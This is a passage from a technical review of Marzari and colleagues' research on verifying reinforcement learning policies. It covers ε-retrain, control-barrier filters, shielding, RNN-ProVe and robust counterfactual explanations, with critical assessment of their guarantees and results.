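| HalfCheetah (running) | 33% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Power grid | 44% | 59% | 58% | 79% |
| Navigation | 46% | 44% | 64% | 56% |

ε-retrain made violations much less frequent for the running robots and slightly less frequent for navigation, but more frequent on the power grid. By the end of training, all the constrained methods met their limits. At that point, the versions without ε-retrain earned more reward on the running tasks, while those with it did better on navigation and the power grid. The method therefore suits cases where violations during training are harmful, provided a simulator can restart the agent in a chosen state.

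For navigation, Marzari and colleagues also formally verified the policies in three of the stored boxes. Policies trained with ε-retrain had the lower violation rate in 10 of 12 comparisons. In one box, the rate was 0.22% with ε-retrain and 0.59% with ordinary PPO. But the boxes came from the ε-retrain runs, so this test favours policies trained in such situations. In selected difficult cases on a real TurtleBot3, the team saw the retrained policy take longer, safer paths where the ordinary one headed straight for a collision.

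Repairing one region may also create problems in another. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) mapped the unsafe inputs of policies for a simple grid world at several points near the end of training. The unsafe regions moved considerably, even though the policies performed about equally well. Amir and colleagues had seen something similar in their pool of 780 policies. In 21 cases with one of the three algorithms, and in one case with PPO, further training made a policy violate a loop property it had satisfied. ε-retrain partly addresses this by collecting new boxes throughout training.

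Corsi and colleagues, including Katz and Farinelli but not Marzari, use Marzari's CountingProVe for first estimates of the violation rate in their study on adversarial inputs. Because CountingProVe is imprecise below 1%, they check any estimate in that range with a formal tool.

Unsafe inputs can matter even when they are rare. Five navigation policies collided in 1–2% of ordinary trials, and unsafe inputs made up 0.8–2.8% of the input space examined. When each policy started near its own unsafe inputs, it collided in 17–23% of trials. When the other four policies started near the first policy's unsafe inputs, they collided in only 1–3% of trials, so each policy needs its own analysis.

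### Correcting actions during operation

A map of unsafe regions can also protect a robot without retraining. In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025), Marzari, Trotti and colleagues place a filter between the policy and the motors. Marzari and Francesco Trotti contributed equally.

The filter uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside a safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Every action must satisfy

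ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so the robot cannot leave.

To build the safe set, Marzari and colleagues record the situations that led to collisions in training, use ε-ProVe to list the unsafe regions around them, and remove those regions. They then define

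h = ‖p − p_obs‖² − d²,

where p is the robot's position, p_obs is the position of a detected obstacle, and d is a safe distance based on the unsafe regions and the sensor's precision. If the policy's action breaks the condition, an optimiser finds the smallest change in forward and turning speed that restores it. Otherwise the action goes through unchanged.

The simulated tests of the filter used a TurtleBot3 indoors and an aquatic drone, a small boat that monitors water quality and has to cope with drift and sensor noise. The tests ran 100 trajectories with policies from three versions of PPO. With the filter there were no collisions, and success rates rose because it also freed stuck robots.

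The only physical test used the TurtleBot3. On average over ten trajectories, collisions fell from 24.9% to zero and success rose from 72.7% to 100%. After ten runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If each of the three policies tested made ten runs, that upper limit is about 10%.

Marzari and colleagues say their framework guarantees safety, but the argument has gaps. ε-ProVe can miss violations, and it checks only the regions around collisions that occurred in training. The filter also depends on an accurate model of how the robot moves. Finally, d depends on the robot's position, but the calculation of ḣ treats it as constant. The absence of collisions has therefore been shown only in experiments so far.

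*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses the same enumeration method to come closer to a proof. Katz is again a co-author, but Marzari is not. The filter is a shield, a program that checks each action against a logical specification and replaces the action if necessary. In a simple two-dimensional navigation task, running the shield at every step made the system 31 to 40 times slower, although the shield changed only 5 to 11% of the actions.

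Corsi and colleagues therefore use ε-ProVe to find regions where the policy is probably safe, and then Marabou to prove that it is. They treat any region that fails the proof as unsafe and turn the shield off only in the proved regions, so a mistake by ε-ProVe wastes computing time but does not endanger the robot. The sampling took four to eight minutes per policy, and the proofs took 1.4 to 2.3 hours. Afterwards, the shield was active 29–45% of the time, and the system ran 13 to 22 times slower than without a shield.

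For mapless navigation, however, Corsi and colleagues skipped the proofs to save time. One policy then needed the shield for only 1.3% of its actions, but they had only probabilistic assurance that switching it off for the rest was safe.

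## What limits does he see, and what is he working on now?

Most of the tools Marzari uses check one decision at a time. He and his co-authors, Bartocci and Marchesini, discuss what this leaves out in their 2026 survey, which is the fullest public account of his views on the field. He appears to have no public talks, interviews or posts on wider AI risk or governance.

### From one decision to many

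In their survey, Marzari and colleagues call single-decision checks the most mature part of the field. Such a check needs no model of the environment, so ordinary neural network verifiers can do it without modification. Only three entries in the survey's table of methods cover more than one step.

The weakness is that a policy can pass the check at every step and still fail, because small errors add up over a long run. A robot might drift slightly towards a wall with each move, for example, without ever making a choice that a single-step property forbids. A property that rules this out has to cover whole trajectories. For a set X₀ of starting states, the survey's navigation example requires that

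sₜ ∉ S_unsafe for every s₀ in X₀ and every t ≥ 0,

where sₜ is the state after t steps and S_unsafe contains the collisions. To check this, a verifier must also know how the environment responds to each action.

The available methods for verifying behavior over long runs all have drawbacks. Reachability analysis tracks the set of possible states from step to step, but its overestimates accumulate, so the computed set may eventually touch an obstacle that the robot would never reach. Temporal logic can express requirements such as "never collide, and eventually reach the goal", but the verifier has to combine the formula with a model of the environment, and the result can be exponentially larger than the original system. Control barrier functions also cover long runs, but if a neural network has learned the function, that network has to be verified too.

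Marzari and colleagues also point out that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks. They conclude that faster tools alone will not be enough, because researchers still have to define what "correct" means for a policy that influences its own future inputs.

### Proof or probability

The survey's case for probabilistic methods starts with running time. Many tools took similar times on ACAS Xu, but on the reinforcement learning tasks exact solvers became slower than methods based on computed ranges as the number of properties grew. Sampling scales better to large networks and also measures how much of the input set is unsafe. Marzari and colleagues add that worst-case methods either miss rare events over long runs or greatly overestimate them.

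However, the survey opens by arguing that testing alone cannot rule out rare failures. Sampling can't either, whereas a proof of safety would. If a sampled guarantee allows 0.5% of inputs to be unsafe, a controller that makes ten decisions a second could meet an unsafe input every 20 seconds on average, assuming its inputs arrive uniformly at random.

The survey's advice is to choose according to the question:

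| What one wants to know | Suggested method |
|---|---|
| Is the action safe for every input near this state? | Reachability with computed ranges |
| What does a failure look like? | A solver that searches for counterexamples |
| How does a large policy behave across many states? | Linear relaxation or probabilistic methods |
| Where are the unsafe regions, and how large are they? | Enumeration, for example with ε-ProVe |
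| Will a whole run stay safe? | Multi-step methods or control-theoretic certificates |

This is sensible guidance on tools, but it doesn't settle how much remaining risk is acceptable. One can also combine the approaches when computing time allows, as Corsi and colleagues did in their work on shielding.

### What the tools cannot yet handle

Most methods assume the environment's dynamics are known or well approximated, but real systems face disturbances and change over time. Marzari and colleagues therefore ask whether a guarantee should cover the policy alone, the policy in one environment, or a whole set of possible environments. Rare events remain difficult because a tiny risk at each step can add up to a large one over a long run.

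Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, pose two problems for verification. Unlike a ReLU network, their attention mechanism can't be split into linear pieces, so many existing techniques work poorly on it. They also take in histories of varying length, which a check on one fixed input does not cover.

The survey gives most space to two other gaps: policies with memory and teams of agents. Marzari had already begun work on both.

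### Policies with memory

A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. In the simplest version,

hₜ = σ(Wₓxₜ + Wₕhₜ₋₁ + b),

where xₜ is the current input, hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, Wₓ, Wₕ and b are learned, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. A robot that sees only the cells next to it can use this memory to keep track of where it has been. It may therefore act differently on two visits to the same place, even if it sees exactly the same thing.

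A verifier has to cover every hidden state that the policy could have on arrival. The usual shortcut gives each number in the hidden state its own interval and allows every combination. If two of the numbers always have opposite signs, for example, this includes states where both are positive, which no real history produces. The verifier may then report violations that could never happen.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to exclude these infeasible states. Counting the violations exactly is #P-hard, because with the observation fixed, the hidden state plays the role of an ordinary input. Their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates the rate instead:

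1. During training, record each state of the environment together with the policy's hidden state at that moment.
2. Train a classifier on these records to recognise which hidden states are feasible in a given state of the environment.
3. Pick a state to verify, sample hidden states from the whole range, and keep those the classifier accepts.
4. Run the policy on each of them and report the share that leads to the forbidden action.

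The total error ε has three parts:

ε = ê + ε_clf + ε_ver

ê is the classifier's error rate on records held out from training, ε_clf allows for sampling error in measuring that rate, and ε_ver allows for sampling error in the violation rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, keeping a sampling error within e, except with probability δ, takes at least ln(2/δ) / (2e²) samples.

Suppose the total error may be 5% and the classifier is wrong 1% of the time. That leaves 2% for each sampling error. Confidence of 99.9% leaves a 0.1% chance of failure, or 0.05% for each step, so each needs

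ln(2/0.0005) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 10,368

samples. (Marzari and Marchesini print 10,362, apparently a slip.) The first step uses held-out records and the second uses accepted hidden states.

They tested the method on grid worlds where about a fifth of the cells are obstacles and the agent sees only neighbouring cells. For comparison, they adapted an existing verifier to compute the rate exactly and also sampled hidden states without the classifier. The table shows averages over ten trained policies, with a million samples per estimate and a stated confidence of 99%.

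| Task | Exact baseline | Time | RNN-ProVe | Time | Without classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | 1.44% | 223 s | 1.42% ± 1.0 | 0.03 s | 23.87% |
| 8×8 grid | 13.01% | 1,051 s | 13.37% ± 1.05 | 0.02 s | 21.24% |
| 16×16 grid | none | stopped at 45 min | 0.79% ± 2.61 | 0.02 s | 4.94% |
| Two agents, 10×10 | not applicable | – | 1.18% ± 1.76 | 0.02 s | – |
| Two agents, 20×20 | not applicable | – | 1.73% ± 2.12 | 0.05 s | – |

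On the 4×4 grid, including infeasible states makes the policy look about 17 times worse than it is. RNN-ProVe is also far faster than the baseline, although its times evidently exclude classifier training. In the last three rows, the stated error is larger than the violation rate, so for the 16×16 grid the guarantee allows a rate anywhere from zero to 3.4%.

### Does the classifier's error carry over?

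Even those margins depend on a doubtful step. Marzari and Marchesini hold out a fifth of their data to test the classifier, but then apply it to hidden states drawn from the whole range. In the grid worlds, it rejects nearly nine out of ten of these states. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the classifier's error only on new points from the same source as the test data, so the held-out error does not bound the error on the states actually sampled.

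A second problem would remain even if the error rates were the same. RNN-ProVe reports violations as a share of the accepted states, while the theorem treats that figure as a share of all hidden states. On the 16×16 grid, the classifier accepted 12.7% of the samples and had a held-out error of 1.64%. If it wrongly rejected 1.64% of all samples and the policy failed on every one of those, the true violation rate among feasible states would be about 12%, far outside the stated margin around 0.79%.

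The best evidence that the classifier works comes from the 4×4 grid, where Marzari and Marchesini could also determine exactly which states were feasible. The baseline gave 1.44% with the exact answer and 1.43% with the classifier, a reassuring match for a network with four hidden units. On the 8×8 grid, however, the baseline used the same classifier as RNN-ProVe, so their agreement tests only the sampling. The larger tasks have no comparison of this kind. One could check the results on those tasks by running the policy many times and counting failures over the hidden states that occur, though this would give more weight to common histories.

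Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that their certificates depend on the classifier's accuracy and on how many of the feasible histories appeared in training. So far the method handles only discrete states, observations and actions. They also advise against using it for very small problems, where listing all the histories may be easier, and for very rare violations. At 99.9% confidence, reducing the sampling error to 0.1% would take about 4.1 million accepted states.

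### Several agents

In the two-agent task, the agents must push a large box that neither can move alone, and each sees only the cell in front of it. The property requires both to push when they are in position. Marzari and Marchesini verify each agent separately and report the higher of the two violation rates, which keeps the computation manageable as the team grows.

By their own definition, though, the team fails if at least one agent does. If two agents each fail on 1.73% of their histories, and never at the same time, the team fails 3.46% of the time. The worst agent's failure rate is therefore only a lower limit on the team's. The survey leaves open the question of when checking each agent separately is enough to guarantee a team's safety. It notes that competing agents would be even harder to verify, because a verifier would have to allow for an opponent's strategy.

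### Explanations that survive retraining

Marzari is also working on counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an input that would alter a decision. In the standard example, a bank's network rejects a loan application from an unemployed 25-year-old with a low credit rating, and the explanation is that a medium rating would have been enough. The applicant spends a year improving the rating, but in that time the bank retrains its network on new data, and the new version rejects the improved application too.

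Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, ask whether an explanation stays valid under every change of at most δ to each of a network's weights. They prove that deciding whether some such change reverses the decision is NP-complete. The proof again starts from 3-SAT. Katz and colleagues used a network's inputs to represent true and false, but here the input is fixed, so Marzari and colleagues use the weights. A weight of δ followed by one of 1/δ turns a constant input of 1 into 1, for true. Changing the first weight to 0 gives 0, for false. The rest of the network checks the formula, so finding a change that reverses the decision means finding values that satisfy the formula.

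Their practical method, APΔS, instead samples 1,378 networks, moving every weight by a random amount of up to δ, and checks that all of them still approve the application. If they do, Wilks's formula gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the networks in the set would approve it. To find the largest δ that an explanation can tolerate, APΔS doubles δ until a sampled network disagrees, then narrows the value by repeated halving. To generate an explanation, it starts with a small change to the original input and allows larger ones until the test succeeds.

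*Probabilistically Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) extends this work for a journal. In the main experiment, Marzari and his colleagues trained a network on half of a dataset, generated 50 explanations, retrained it on all the data and checked how many explanations still held. The table compares APΔS with a method that requires a proof for every network in the set. "Distance" measures how much the applicant would have to change, so lower is better.

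| Dataset | Still valid, proof | Distance, proof | Still valid, APΔS | Distance, APΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 100% | 0.212 | 100% | 0.072 |
| no2 | 100% | 0.059 | 100% | 0.042 |
| Small business loans | 100% | 0.018 | 100% | 0.009 |
| Credit | 100% | 0.031 | 94% | 0.028 |

The explanations from APΔS required smaller changes than those from the proof-based method on all four datasets, and a few of them became invalid on only one dataset. They also looked more like real cases on the diabetes and business loan data, where many from the proof-based method were outliers. Only 14% to 78% of the explanations from ROAR, an earlier method that also aims for robustness on average, stayed valid.

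However, the guarantees do not explain these results. On the credit data, Marzari and colleagues allowed for changes of up to 0.05 in each weight, but retraining moved at least one weight by 1.28. On the other three datasets, the largest change was two to four times the allowance. Retraining also shifts the weights together in response to new data, while APΔS moves each one independently at random. The 99.5% is therefore not the probability that an explanation will survive real retraining, although Marzari and colleagues treat it that way in the 2024 paper.

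Since APΔS only needs to run a network, it works with many architectures. Marzari and colleagues applied it to tabular-data transformers with hundreds of thousands of parameters, so sampling can avoid part of the difficulty the survey describes. However, these networks made single classifications and did not control an agent over time.

### PROVE-IT

PROVE-IT extends the two aims of Marzari's thesis, safety and explanation, to sequences of decisions. Marzari plans to develop statistical guarantees for learned policies, along with counterfactual explanations that stay valid and make sense to human operators. The main application is energy, including smart grids.

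Suppose a policy recommends disconnecting a power line. Verification could estimate how often the policy's recommendations would overload another line, and an explanation could show the operator how much lower demand would have had to be for the policy to leave the line connected. The operator would then have some basis for accepting or overruling the recommendation.

Marzari was working towards this before the project began. *Tackling Environment Sustainability Challenges via Reinforcement Learning and Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2025) discusses power grids and water monitoring, where a controller must handle uncertain dynamics, long-term goals and strict physical limits. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini (2025) discuss how to explain grid-control policies and describe RL2Grid, a set of test problems developed with companies that run transmission networks.

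Several weaknesses in his current methods will matter for power grids. ε-retrain led to more frequent constraint violations during training on its power grid task, and RNN-ProVe cannot yet handle continuous quantities such as voltage. Explanations are also harder to define over a sequence of steps, because changing one reading may change the policy's action and so everything it observes afterwards.
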